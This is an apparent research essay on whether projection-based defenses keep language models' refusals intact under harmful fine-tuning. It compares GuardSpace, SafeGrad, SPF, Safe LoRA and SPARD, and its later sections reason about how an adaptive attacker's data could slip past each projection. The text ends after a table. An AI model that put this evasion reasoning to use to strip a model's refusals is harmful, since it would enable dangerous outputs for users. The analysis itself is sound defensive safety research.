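# Can projection-based safety preservation withstand adaptive harmful fine-tuning?

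## What is the projection meant to protect against?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that deliberately or accidentally weakens a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Companies train their chat models to decline requests for help with, for example, making a weapon or committing fraud. Some also let customers train the model further on their own examples, which can undo the refusal training. Researchers have proposed dozens of countermeasures since 2023. One family, the projection defenses, edits each change that the customer's data would make to the model's weights. The provider works out which part of the change would disturb refusals, removes that part and applies the rest.

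The harder question is what happens when the customer knows about the deletion and picks the data accordingly.

### Refusals, gradients and adapters

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities it computes from its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. It first learns from a large amount of text, and then the developer trains it to behave as an assistant, which includes refusing harmful requests. In the simplest form of refusal training, the developer collects harmful prompts, pairs each with a written refusal and trains the model until the refusal becomes the likely answer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* with about 10,000 toxic prompts and refusals that GPT-4o had written. The resulting models gave no unsafe answers on the paper's main safety test.

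Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the answers it should give. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer changes the weights by a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, then repeats this with the next batch of examples. Fine-tuning is the same process on a smaller dataset, starting from a model that has already been trained.

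Training every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many experiments in this field use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains only an additive correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 correction, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

### What a projection removes

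In a model with only two weights, a gradient is an arrow in a plane. The provider keeps a safety sample, a set of harmful prompts that may be paired with refusals, and uses it to measure how far the model has moved from safe behavior. The gradient of that measure is the alignment gradient. If it is a = (0, 2), safety depends only on the second weight and gets worse as that weight grows.

Now the customer's data produce the gradient g = (3, −1). The optimizer steps against it, which lowers the first weight and raises the second, and the rise in the second weight is what harms safety. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, correct such a gradient with this formula:

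g′ = g − (g·a / ‖a‖²) a

Here g·a is 3×0 + (−1)×2 = −2, and the squared length of a is 4, so g′ = (3, −1) + ½ (0, 2) = (3, 0). The correction removes the component along the second weight and leaves the first unchanged, so the customer's task keeps any gain from the first weight but loses any gain from the second. SafeGrad applies the correction only when g·a is negative, meaning the two gradients conflict. A real alignment gradient has components along all the trainable weights, but the arithmetic is the same.

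Since g′·a = 0, a very small step along g′ leaves the safety loss unchanged, but this holds only for one step and one safety sample.

Other defenses choose what to delete using a null space, the set of directions that a matrix maps to zero. For example, the one-row matrix (0 2) maps (3, 0) to 0×3 + 2×0 = 0, and its null space is the whole horizontal axis. In a defense, the matrix stores the numbers that a layer receives as input when the model reads the harmful prompts in the safety sample. If an update ΔW gives ΔW x = 0 for every stored input x, then (W + ΔW)x = Wx, and the layer's output on those inputs does not change. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) constrains its updates in this way.

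### Why further training undoes refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if the customer uploads nothing harmful. Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The share of harmful test prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the same 100 examples did not raise the rate (2.4%), but 5,000 Alpaca examples raised it to 44.8%.

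*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of safety during fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while learning a later one. Nothing in the customer's training objective rewards refusals, so the weights that produce them are free to change. Harmful examples also push those weights directly away from refusal. Yi and colleagues measured this push as the cosine similarity between the customer's gradient and the alignment gradient, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. It was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were.

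However, conflict between gradients can't fully explain the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues also selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Training on them still produced 52.7% unsafe answers, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. If this holds generally, a projection that acts only on conflict addresses one cause of safety loss and may miss another. But this result comes from full fine-tuning, while Yi and colleagues used LoRA, which damages safety less at that scale.

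Refusals also seem easy to disrupt. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) summarizes the view, from one line of work, that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. Measurements in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fit that view. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Yet the model may not have lost the underlying distinction. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, they recovered 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance. After the 100-example run, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. Fine-tuning therefore appears to override refusals more than it erases them, which leaves a preservation method something to protect but also means that a small change in the wrong place is enough to suppress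 refusals.

### Measuring the damage

The experiments use three numbers. The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier marks as unsafe, so lower is safer. Fine-tuning accuracy (FA) is the model's accuracy on the customer's legitimate task after training. The poison ratio is the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning dataset. At a ratio of 0.1, a dataset of 1,000 examples contains 100 harmful ones.

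Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a Google Gemma model without any defense, using movie-review classification as the legitimate task. HS was 34.9% at a poison ratio of 0.05 and 51.0% at 0.1, then leveled off near 54%. FA stayed at about 94% throughout, so a provider who checked only whether the customer's task had worked would not notice the rise in HS.

HS figures from different papers are hard to compare because papers judge answers in different ways. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), lists several methods, including a moderation model, a five-point rating by GPT-4 and a search for fixed phrases. Many papers instead report an "attack success rate", which is usually the same kind of percentage. The classifiers also make mistakes. Huang, Hu and colleagues tested one common moderation model and found that it passed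 7.71% of harmful items and flagged 3.64% of harmless ones, so even a model that never gave a harmful answer could have an HS of a few percent.

### Who controls what

A fine-tuning API lets users submit data, which the provider uses to train a model that it hosts without releasing the weights. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, users control only the data they upload. Actual services have given users slightly more control. OpenAI, for example, let customers configure some hyperparameters (the settings of the training run) from a dashboard. The provider still chooses the loss, the optimizer and the safety sample, and serves the model from its own machines after training.

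A projection defense depends on the provider running the fine-tuning. The provider's code computes the alignment gradient and applies the projection, so the customer cannot skip it. Anyone who trains openly downloadable weights on their own hardware can leave it out. The safety sample can be small. Yi and colleagues used 100 examples by default and got equally good results with 20. Huang and colleagues insist that the provider's harmful examples must differ from the attacker's, because a test with the same examples would not show whether the defense works against unfamiliar ones.

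The provider may also filter uploads, in which case the projection has to protect against what the filter misses. The moderation model from the survey would miss about one harmful example in thirteen. *Booster* (2024), which describes a different type of defense, assumes that nobody can separate the harmful data from the rest. A filter for harmful content would also miss harmless data that still weaken refusals.

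OpenAI is closing the self-serve fine-tuning platform that much of this literature takes as its setting. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will stay in service until OpenAI retires their base models. The setting still exists for a narrower range of customers. The company Tessl wrote on its blog that enterprise customers could still get managed fine-tuning of Gemini through Google and of Claude through Amazon.

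### Honest users and two kinds of attacker

Papers on harmful fine-tuning often group together people with quite different goals. The survey's threat model, for instance, allows any poison ratio from zero upwards, which makes harmless fine-tuning a special case of an attack. This is convenient for setting up experiments but less helpful for working out whom a defense would stop.

An honest user who fine-tunes a model to be a better math tutor or review classifier can erode its safety by accident, and how much depends on the task. Alssum and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model safety training, then fine-tuned it on clean data with LoRA. After training on math word problems, 66.0% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 6.2% after movie reviews. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the figures were 76.7% and 78.3%. Most of the damage on the math task therefore came with the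 clean data, while nearly all of it on the review task came with the harmful data. Honest users may also upload files containing harmful text they never noticed, which Huang and colleagues consider more common than deliberate attack.

An oblivious attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests, and submits harmful data without taking the defense into account. Yi and colleagues simulate this attacker by mixing a fixed share of harmful questions and answers into a legitimate dataset. They use the same mixture against every defense they compare, so the data is not tailored to projection.

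An adaptive attacker has the same access to the data and perhaps a few settings, but knows the defense and tailors the data and settings to it. This knowledge may be partial, since anyone can read a published method but the provider may keep the safety sample secret. Even then, an attacker can make a fair guess at the sample's contents, because researchers draw their harmful prompts from the same few public datasets.

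Testing with a high poison ratio doesn't show whether the defense can withstand an adaptive attacker, because it only adds more of the same material. An adaptive attacker might upload a file with a poison ratio of zero, made up entirely of examples that look innocent or that teach the model an obedient persona.

### What would count as a break

A projection defense fails if HS rises well above the starting model's while the projection stays on. Each part of this definition needs some justification.

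The baseline is the starting model because the defense is supposed to preserve that model's safety. Papers more often compare a defended model with an undefended one, which measures how much the defense helps. A method that lowers HS from 54% to 25% helps, but if the model started at 6%, about a fifth of the harmful prompts it used to handle safely now get an unsafe answer. Starting scores vary, so they need to be measured each time. Guo and colleagues found 6.2% for their Llama model, 7.3% for the comparable Qwen model, and zero for the versions they had given extra safety training.

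"Well above" leaves room for noise. With 1,000 test prompts and an HS near 6%, chance alone can move the figure by about 1.5 points either way, and classifier errors can add to that. A rise to 8% is therefore weak evidence of a real increase, while a rise to 30% is strong evidence.

The projection has to stay on because switching it off, or training a copy of the model elsewhere, bypasses the defense without testing it. But running the projection correctly at every step does not prove that the model is safe. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while forcing its weights to stay close to those of the safe original. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while HS rose from 8 to 73. They limited distance rather than using a projection, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that a model can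 satisfy a constraint and still lose its refusals. Safety therefore has to be judged by HS on prompts outside the safety sample. FA should be reported too, since a provider could keep HS at its starting value by discarding every update, which would leave the customer with the original model.

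## How do projection defenses work, and what does each guarantee?

To protect refusals, a provider must choose what to hold fixed while the customer's data change the rest of the model. Some defenses hold the outputs of individual layers fixed. Others hold a safety loss fixed at each small step, and others correct the weights after the update. None holds HS itself fixed, so each guarantee protects actual refusals only if holding the chosen quantity fixed also preserves them.

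### Fixing a layer's outputs

Before any training, a provider using GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, runs several hundred harmful prompts through the model and records the inputs to each linear layer. For each layer, these inputs form a matrix X with one column per token. Most of the tests use Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, where each column has 4,096 entries in most layers.

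The provider then computes C = XXᵀ. The eigenvectors of C are directions in the layer's input space, and each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the stored inputs along that direction. If an eigenvalue is zero, no stored input has any component along its eigenvector. GuardSpace collects these unused directions as the columns of a matrix Q̂ and forms the projector

P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ

Multiplying an input by P keeps only the part that lies along unused directions, so Px = 0 for every stored input x.

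Training then works as in LoRA, with P inserted. The layer computes (W′ + BAP)x, where W′ is the original matrix W minus the starting value of BAP, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. For a stored input, Px is zero, so the layer returns Wx however training changes B and A. For a math question, Px is generally not zero, so training can change the layer's output.

If C really has zero eigenvalues, this guarantee holds for any training data, optimizer and number of steps. It also extends through the network. If the first layer's outputs on a stored prompt don't change, the second layer's inputs don't change either, and so on up to the final token probabilities.

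However, X contains the inputs from prompts, not from answers, so the guarantee fixes only the model's probability distribution for the first token of its reply to each stored prompt. After that, the reply itself becomes part of the model's input, and the layers receive inputs that X may not cover. The guarantee also doesn't apply to prompts outside the sample, though the paper argues that the null space should generalize to them if the stored prompts cover enough kinds of malicious request.

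### Is there a null space to project onto?

The exact guarantee requires C to have eigenvalues equal to zero, but it may have none. GuardSpace builds P from 520 prompts, and a one-sentence request is usually longer than eight tokens. Even eight tokens per prompt would give 4,160 columns, enough to span a 4,096-dimensional input space if 4,096 of them are independent. In that case, C has no zero eigenvalue, P is the zero matrix, and the adapters cannot change anything.

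Yet the adapters clearly learned. Accuracy on SST-2, a movie-review dataset, rose from 28.9% before fine-tuning to 95.6% after, so P was not zero. This could be because the implementation treats small eigenvalues as zero, or because it stores fewer columns, perhaps one per prompt, which would leave at least 3,576 unused directions. The paper describes keeping eigenvectors whose eigenvalues "are zero" but gives neither a numerical cutoff nor a sequence length. In a different step, it adds positive values to the diagonal of C in case C is not invertible, which suggests that C may or may not have zero eigenvalues.

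This matters because a cutoff weakens the guarantee. Suppose P keeps every direction whose eigenvalue is at most ε, and let ΔW be the change that training makes to BA. The squared changes in the layer's output, summed over all stored tokens, then come to at most

ε‖ΔW‖²

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. A small ε still helps, but the outputs are no longer fixed, and the bound grows with the size of the update, over which the customer's data have some influence. If the implementation instead stored one column per prompt, the guarantee could be exact but would cover far fewer inputs.

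HS after fine-tuning was 24.8% with 120 prompts, but it fell to between 4% and 6% above 220 prompts and then leveled off. Accuracy stayed stable throughout. If new prompts had been using up an exact null space, accuracy should eventually have dropped. Either a cutoff or a small number of stored columns could explain why it didn't, and the sample-size results don't show which explanation is right.

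### How GuardSpace performs

The main poisoning test uses 1,000 training examples, some harmful and the rest from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. At a poison ratio of 0.2, the undefended LoRA model reached an HS of 60.0%. AsFT, an earlier defense that penalizes updates for moving away from the direction in which alignment moved the weights, reached 20.8%. GuardSpace stayed at 2.4%, the same as the model before fine-tuning, and its accuracy of 24.4% was about equal to LoRA's 24.6%.

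GuardSpace's HS ranged from 1.2% to 3.6% across all five ratios from zero to 0.2, and these differences are probably noise. Nearly all the HS figures in the comparison are multiples of 0.4%, which would fit a test set of 250 prompts. With a set that size, 1.2% is three unsafe answers and 3.6% is nine. The undefended model's HS also fell from 56.0% to 34.0% between ratios of 0.1 and 0.15 before rising to 60.0%, so single runs seem to vary a good deal. The gap between 2.4% and 60.0% is far too large to be noise.

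The projector accounts for nearly all of GuardSpace's reduction in HS. GuardSpace also chooses special starting values for the adapters. It multiplies W by C, which magnifies the parts of W that respond to harmful prompts, and builds B and A from the 128 components that respond least. In an ablation at a poison ratio of 0.1, HS was 3.6% with both the projector and the special starting values, 5.2% with the projector and ordinary LoRA starting values, and 52.0% with the special starting values but no projector. Plain LoRA had an HS of 56.0%.

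The choice of harmful prompts mattered less than their number. The paper compares three collections and a mixture of them, and its method beat AsFT on both HS and accuracy with each. One of the collections, the default source for P, is called RealToxicityPrompts in the paper, but the citation and download link both lead to SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. Anyone trying to reproduce X would need to know which of the two was used.

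### Removing conflict from the gradient

SafeGrad leaves the layers' outputs free to change and works on the gradient. When the customer's gradient g conflicts with the alignment gradient a, it uses the corrected gradient g′ from the two-weight example. Yi and colleagues then add the alignment gradient itself:

g_final = g′ + ρa

The default value of ρ is 1. In the example, g′ was (3, 0) and a was (0, 2), so the final gradient is (3, 2). Stepping against it lowers the second weight, which makes the model safer. SafeGrad therefore trains the model on safety data at every step, in addition to filtering the gradient from the customer's data.

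To first order, SafeGrad does more than preserve safety. The inner product of g_final and a is at least ρ‖a‖², so a small enough step lowers the safety loss on the current batch whenever a is not zero. But the added gradient might achieve much of this without projection. If SafeGrad used g + ρa, the safety loss would still fall unless the conflict between g and a outweighed the added term. At the cosine of −0.16 that Yi and colleagues measured on fully harmful data, projection is needed to lower the safety loss only when ρa is no more than 0.16 times as long as g.

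Yi and colleagues compute the alignment gradient from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of drift that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they move apart. They compare the token probabilities of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original, using the prompts in the safety sample. The two models are identical before the first update, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first update is therefore unfiltered, and the projection can act only once the model has begun to drift.

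When a Gemma model was fine-tuned on movie reviews with SafeGrad, HS stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% at poison ratios from 0.05 to 0.25. Without a defense, HS rose from 34.9% to about 54%. SafeGrad lowered accuracy by roughly half a point. With SafeInstr, a simpler method that mixes refusals into the customer's data, HS rose from 3.1% to 37.5% over the same range. SafeGrad therefore helps a great deal, but the tables don't give the Gemma model's HS before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether it fully preserves the starting level.

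It is hard to tell which part of SafeGrad makes it effective. Yi and colleagues vary ρ between 0.5 and 100, which changes HS only from 4.4% to 3.4%, but they never set it to zero or keep the added gradient while switching off the projection. In their ablation, the choice of alignment loss made a large difference. With ten safety examples, HS was 4.6% using KL divergence and 31.5% using ordinary training on written refusals.

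SafeInstr offers a rough comparison with the version of SafeGrad that also trains on written refusals. At a poison ratio of 0.2, SafeInstr scored 32.7% and this version of SafeGrad scored 11.7%, which suggests that the projection contributes something. But the two methods also differ in how much safety training they provide. SafeInstr spreads 100 refusals among 1,000 customer examples, while SafeGrad gives the safety sample its own full-weight gradient at every step.

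Yi and colleagues reported an average HS of 3.8% for SafeGrad on GSM8K with Gemma, but another group's retest went much worse. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran SafeGrad on GSM8K data with added harmful examples equal to a tenth of the math set. They counted an answer as unsafe if GPT-4o-mini rated its harmfulness above 2 on a five-point scale, and averaged the results over four sources of harmful data. The unsafe share rose from 19.0% before fine-tuning to 30.2% after on a Qwen model, and from 30.6% to 71.8% on a small Llama model. With one of the four sources, the Llama model's share reached 98.4%.

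Several differences could explain the gap. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher, tested different models and judged answers more strictly. They were also comparing SafeGrad with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. Still, at an average of 71.8%, the defense clearly failed when judged against the starting model. The data in this test was not adapted to the defense, so an oblivious attacker seems able to defeat it in some settings.

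### Removing a whole safety subspace

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, delete more than one direction. Their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning or SPF, uses a single safety example throughout training, a question about how to bypass safety checks paired with a refusal. When the gradient of that example conflicts with the customer's, SPF arranges both as matrices, one per block of weights. It applies a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent components ordered by size, to the safety gradient and keeps the directions of the k largest components as the columns of U. The customer's gradient matrix G_u then becomes

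G = G_u − UUᵀG_u

With k = 10 and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, SPF removes 40,960 dimensions, while SafeGrad removes one direction across all the trainable weights. Those 40,960 are about 0.24% of the matrix's dimensions, so most of the customer's update remains. SPF never adds the alignment gradient.

SPF also comes with a bound on how much the safety loss can rise. A step at a right angle to the safety gradient causes no change to first order, so only the curvature of the loss is left. If β limits how fast the safety gradient can change and η is the learning rate, one step raises the safety loss by at most

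½ β η² ‖G‖²

where ‖G‖² is the squared length of the projected gradient over all blocks. Over a run of T steps, the expected rise is at most

β η (customer's loss at the start − customer's loss at the end) + ½ β L η³ T σ²

Here L limits how fast the customer's gradient can change, and σ² measures how much that gradient varies between batches. The first term grows as the model fits the customer's data better, and the second grows with the number of steps. A lower learning rate shrinks both. The formula doesn't depend on whether the data are harmful, so the bound allows more damage from any dataset that the model learns thoroughly. The bound applies to a loss and doesn't directly limit how many refusals change.

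The proof makes two assumptions that the experiments don't meet. One is that the projection removes the whole safety gradient. Zhang and colleagues found that the ten largest components held 85% of the safety gradient's squared length in a Llama model, which leaves a remainder about 39% as long as the original gradient. The customer's update can still conflict with that remainder, and then the first-order term does not vanish.

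The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Rescaling can make orthogonal vectors no longer orthogonal. For example, (1, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 1), but if the optimizer halves the first entry, it becomes (0.5, −1), which is not. SafeGrad has the same weakness, because Yi and colleagues also train with AdamW. GuardSpace avoids it by building P into the layer, so the projection still applies however the optimizer changes B and A.

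SPF's reported results are nonetheless good. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs for five passes through the data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful test prompts that got harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 95.5% without a defense, but only to 1.9% with SPF. For a Mistral model, it rose from 23.6% to 98.5% without a defense and to 24.0% with SPF. When they mixed the harmful pairs with GSM8K, the Llama model trained with SPF gave no harmful answers on the test and solved 84.7% of the math problems, compared with 84.9% without SPF. Removing ten directions was enough to bring harmful answers close to zero, and removing 100 or more noticeably reduced math accuracy.

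Some of these results are better than the method should produce. After training on clean math data with SPF, Mistral's share of harmful answers fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, although SPF never trains the model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues attribute such improvements to customer updates that happen to agree with the safety gradient, since SPF leaves those updates intact. That is possible, but ordinary fine-tuning contains the same helpful updates and raised Mistral's share to 29.4%. For this explanation to hold, the helpful updates would have to far outweigh everything else that survives the projection.

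### Correcting the weights after training

*Safe LoRA* (2024) needs neither a safety sample nor any change to the training run. The provider takes two versions of a model, one before and one after alignment, such as the base and chat versions of Llama 2. For each layer, V is the difference between their weight matrices. The paper assumes that V spans a safety-related subspace and projects the finished LoRA update ΔW onto it:

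Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, ΔW → ĈΔW

Safe LoRA keeps the part of the update that lies in the alignment subspace and deletes the rest, whereas SafeGrad and SPF delete what lies along the safety directions. It applies this projection only in layers where the cosine similarity between the update and its projection falls below a threshold. Projecting about 11% of the layers was enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%.

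The formula has a problem when V is square, as it is for the Llama 2 attention matrices that the paper modifies. If V is invertible, the formula simplifies to the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. If V is not invertible, neither is VᵀV, so the formula is undefined. The reported effect of Ĉ must therefore depend on how the code computes the inverse numerically, much as GuardSpace's null space depends on which values are treated as zero.

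The paper also offers a faster approximation, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. (This C is unrelated to the C in GuardSpace.) It reweights the update and isn't a projection in the mathematical sense, since doubling V doubles C. If V stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.1, C keeps about 99.5% of the update along the first and 1% along the second, while an exact projection would keep both in full. C therefore shrinks an update in directions where alignment barely moved the weights, which probably explains why the approximation can work when the exact formula should do nothing.

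After training on 100 purely harmful examples, the model with the faster operator had an average harmfulness rating of 1.055, compared with 1.18 for Ĉ, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). It also scored higher on conversation quality, 6.34 against 5.96 out of 10. The provider projected every layer for that dataset, which makes sense when the data contain nothing worth learning.

Mixed data are harder to defend against. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reports that on GSM8K, Safe LoRA's HS was 22.8% at a poison ratio of 0.05 and 40.8% at 0.2, with accuracy about the same as plain LoRA's. Safe LoRA does not guarantee against such results, because an update's position in a subspace does not determine how the model will answer any particular prompt.

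### Correcting the weights between steps

Chen and colleagues treat safe fine-tuning as an optimization problem with a limit. The model should fit the customer's data as well as possible while its loss on a set of refusals stays at or below a threshold τ. Their method, SPARD, first takes an ordinary step on the customer's data, which moves the weights to θ⁺. It then measures the safety loss ℓ there. If ℓ is no higher than τ, the step stands. Otherwise SPARD computes the safety gradient g at θ⁺ and moves the weights to

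θ_new = θ⁺ − ((ℓ − τ) / ‖g‖²) g

This is the nearest point at which a straight-line approximation of the safety loss equals τ. With g = (0, 2), ℓ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the correction lowers the second weight by 0.15. The slope along that weight is 2, so the predicted loss falls by 0.3, to the threshold. The true loss is curved, so Chen and colleagues claim only that the result satisfies the limit "up to first order".

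In practice the correction rarely goes that far, because SPARD caps the factor in front of g to keep training stable. Chen and colleagues set the cap equal to the learning rate, 0.00005. In the example, the uncapped factor is 0.075, so the capped step lowers the predicted loss by 0.0002 instead of 0.3. With the cap, fully correcting an overshoot of 0.3 would require a gradient longer than about 77. Whenever the cap applies, the correction is an ordinary training step on the safety data.

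The plain-language summary on the conference page for *SPARD* describes a system that "mathematically corrects it back to a safe state". That fits the uncapped formula better than the capped method that produced the main results. When Chen and colleagues removed the cap in a test on Qwen, the average unsafe share fell from 9.5% to 5.0%, but math accuracy also fell, from 85.8% to 81.9%. A provider that uses the cap therefore gives up part of the guarantee in exchange for a more useful model. Each check uses a single safety example, so even an uncapped correction enforces the limit on only one example at a time.

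SPARD chooses those examples after seeing the customer's file. It gives every candidate i a relevance score q_i, its highest similarity to any item in the file, and favors a set S in proportion to

∏ q_i^(2β) × det(L_S)

The product runs over the examples in S. L_S is a matrix of the similarities between them, and its determinant is large when they differ from one another. The exponent β, set to 4, controls how much relevance counts. In a test with one source of harmful data, raising the average similarity of the safety examples to the file cut the unsafe share from 68.8% to 11.4%. At the highest similarity, the unsafe share rose again to 16.6%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to redundant examples that cover too few kinds of harm.

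With this selection, SPARD left both models safer than they were before fine-tuning. The average unsafe share fell from 19.0% to 9.5% for Qwen and from 30.6% to 12.1% for the small Llama model. Math accuracy was about one point lower than with undefended fine-tuning for both models. When SPARD picked its safety examples at random, Qwen's unsafe share was 15.9%, still below where it started. SPARD added only 8% to training time, compared with 54% for SafeGrad.

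However, the test favors the defense because Chen and colleagues drew both the provider's refusals and the attacker's harmful answers from the training portions of the same four datasets. The provider may have held refusals to the same questions that the attacker's file answered, or to close variants of them. Huang and colleagues warned against this kind of overlap, which matters especially for a method that searches its pool for examples resembling the customer's file. The results show that SPARD works well when the provider already has suitable refusals, but they are weaker evidence of how it performs when a customer's data resemble nothing in the pool.

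### The guarantees side by side

The table lists what each method holds fixed under its own formula, with the condition that the guarantee needs.

| Method | What it holds fixed | On which inputs | Exact or first-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardSpace | Each adapted layer's output, and so the probabilities for the first answer token | The stored harmful prompts | Exact if C has zero eigenvalues; otherwise approximate, with an error that grows with the update |
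| SafeGrad | The safety loss, which should not rise | The current batch from the safety sample | First-order, for plain gradient steps |
| SPF | The safety loss, which should not rise | One safety example | First-order, for plain gradient steps, if k directions contain the whole safety gradient |
| Safe LoRA | The subspace in which a projected layer's update lies | None | No guarantee about outputs or loss |
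| SPARD | The safety loss, at or below τ | One safety example per step | First-order, and only when the cap does not apply |

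## Can a harmful update survive the projection?

A harmful update can survive whenever the attacker's prompts differ from the safety sample in a way the projection doesn't cover. The projection then weakens the update but doesn't stop it. For a single linear layer, a short calculation shows by how much.

### What gets through one layer

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where x is the activation, the list of numbers the layer receives for one token. Let δ be the gradient of the customer's loss with respect to y. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ changes yᵢ in proportion to xⱼ, so the gradient with respect to W is δxᵀ. A training step of size η changes W by −ηδxᵀ, which changes the layer's output on the same x by −η‖x‖²δ.

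With GuardSpace's projector P in place, the trainable weights receive Px instead of x and their gradient becomes δ(Px)ᵀ. The same step now changes the output by −η‖Px‖²δ. The output moves in the same direction as before but less far, and the share of the effect that survives is

‖Px‖² / ‖x‖²

If a layer has three inputs and the safety sample contains a single activation, (1, 0, 0), the projector sets the first entry of its input to zero. It changes a new harmful prompt's activation from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0, 0.6, 0). The squared length falls from 1 to 0.36, so 36% of the step's effect remains, even though the new activation and the stored one have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

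That 36% limits how fast training changes the output, but not how far. To raise one output by 1 on the new prompt, training has to change the weights by (0, 1.67, 0), since 1.67 × 0.6 = 1. This change adds nothing to the output on the stored prompt, so the guarantee holds however far training moves the output on the new prompt. Without the projection, the smallest update with the same effect on the new prompt would be (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1, so the projection only makes the update 1.67 times as long.

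GuardSpace trains the product BA instead of a full matrix, so the exact share of an update that survives also depends on the current values of B and A. But a training prompt can still change the weights only through Px, so some of its update generally survives unless Px is zero, in which case none does.

An attack is useful only if the harm also spreads from the training prompts to other requests. If training uses x and a later request has the activation z, a step changes the output on z in proportion to Px·Pz. For z = (0.8, 0, 0.6), this product is zero because x and z overlap only in the direction that P deletes, even though each keeps 36% of its squared length. For z = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection reduces the product from 0.96 to 0.48, so half the effect remains. A surviving update therefore threatens other harmful requests only if their activations overlap with those of the training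 prompts in directions that the safety sample missed.

Multiplying the shares that survive at each layer would not give a correct figure for the whole network. For a new prompt, any change that survives the first layer alters the second layer's input, and therefore the share that survives at the second layer.

### How much of a real prompt lies outside the sample?

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* cites low HS as evidence that its projection carries over to new prompts, but does not measure Px on them. The nearest measurement is in *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a different null-space defense for models whose weights are mostly public. The method stores the hidden states (the model's internal numbers) that harmful examples produce after the last layer, and computes a projector onto the null space of those states. During later training, it projects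 each example's hidden state and divides the projected length by the original length. If this ratio, which is the square root of the survival share, is low enough, the method stops that example's gradient.

On a Qwen model, harmful examples that the provider had not stored tended to have lower ratios than harmless ones. Blocking the directions of 100 harmful examples therefore tended to remove more from other harmful examples than from harmless ones, which supports the hope behind GuardSpace.

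However, the two groups overlap. Huang and colleagues set their threshold at the highest ratio found among the provider's harmful examples, including 100 that were not used to build the null space. With examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers, this threshold also stopped 21% of harmless examples on the Qwen model and 31% on a Llama model, so on each model at least one harmful example had a higher ratio than those harmless examples. On two other benchmarks every harmless example passed, but the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the provider had stored, so the harmful ratios were close to zero by construction.

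The paper also warns that small changes in input format can make the null space ineffective, which matters because an adaptive attacker chooses the format. Its measurements come from only the last layer, whereas GuardSpace projects the inputs of many layers, so they are only a rough guide to the share of an update that would survive GuardSpace's projection.

One of GuardSpace's own tests may show a harmful update surviving the projection. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* varied how many components of the original weights went into the trainable adapters. HS stayed low with 128 to 512 components and jumped with 1,024. According to the paper, the larger set begins to include parts of the weights that matter for safety, which training can then alter. But if the projector had shielded all harmful prompts, making those parts trainable should have done no damage. Some of the change probably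 reached the test prompts, either through activations outside the sample or through the later tokens of the answer.

### Most of a harmful gradient gets past SafeGrad

How much of the customer's gradient g survives SafeGrad depends on the angle between g and the alignment gradient a. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine of this angle at five poison ratios. The last two columns below follow from the cosine by Pythagoras' theorem, since the removed part and the remainder are at right angles. For wholly harmful data, the remainder is √(1 − 0.16²) = 98.7% as long as g.

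| Harmful share of the data | Cosine of g with a | Length of the removed part | Length of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | nothing removed | 100% |
| 25% | −0.05 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | −0.09 | 9% | 99.6% |
| 75% | −0.13 | 13% | 99.2% |
| 100% | −0.16 | 16% | 98.7% |

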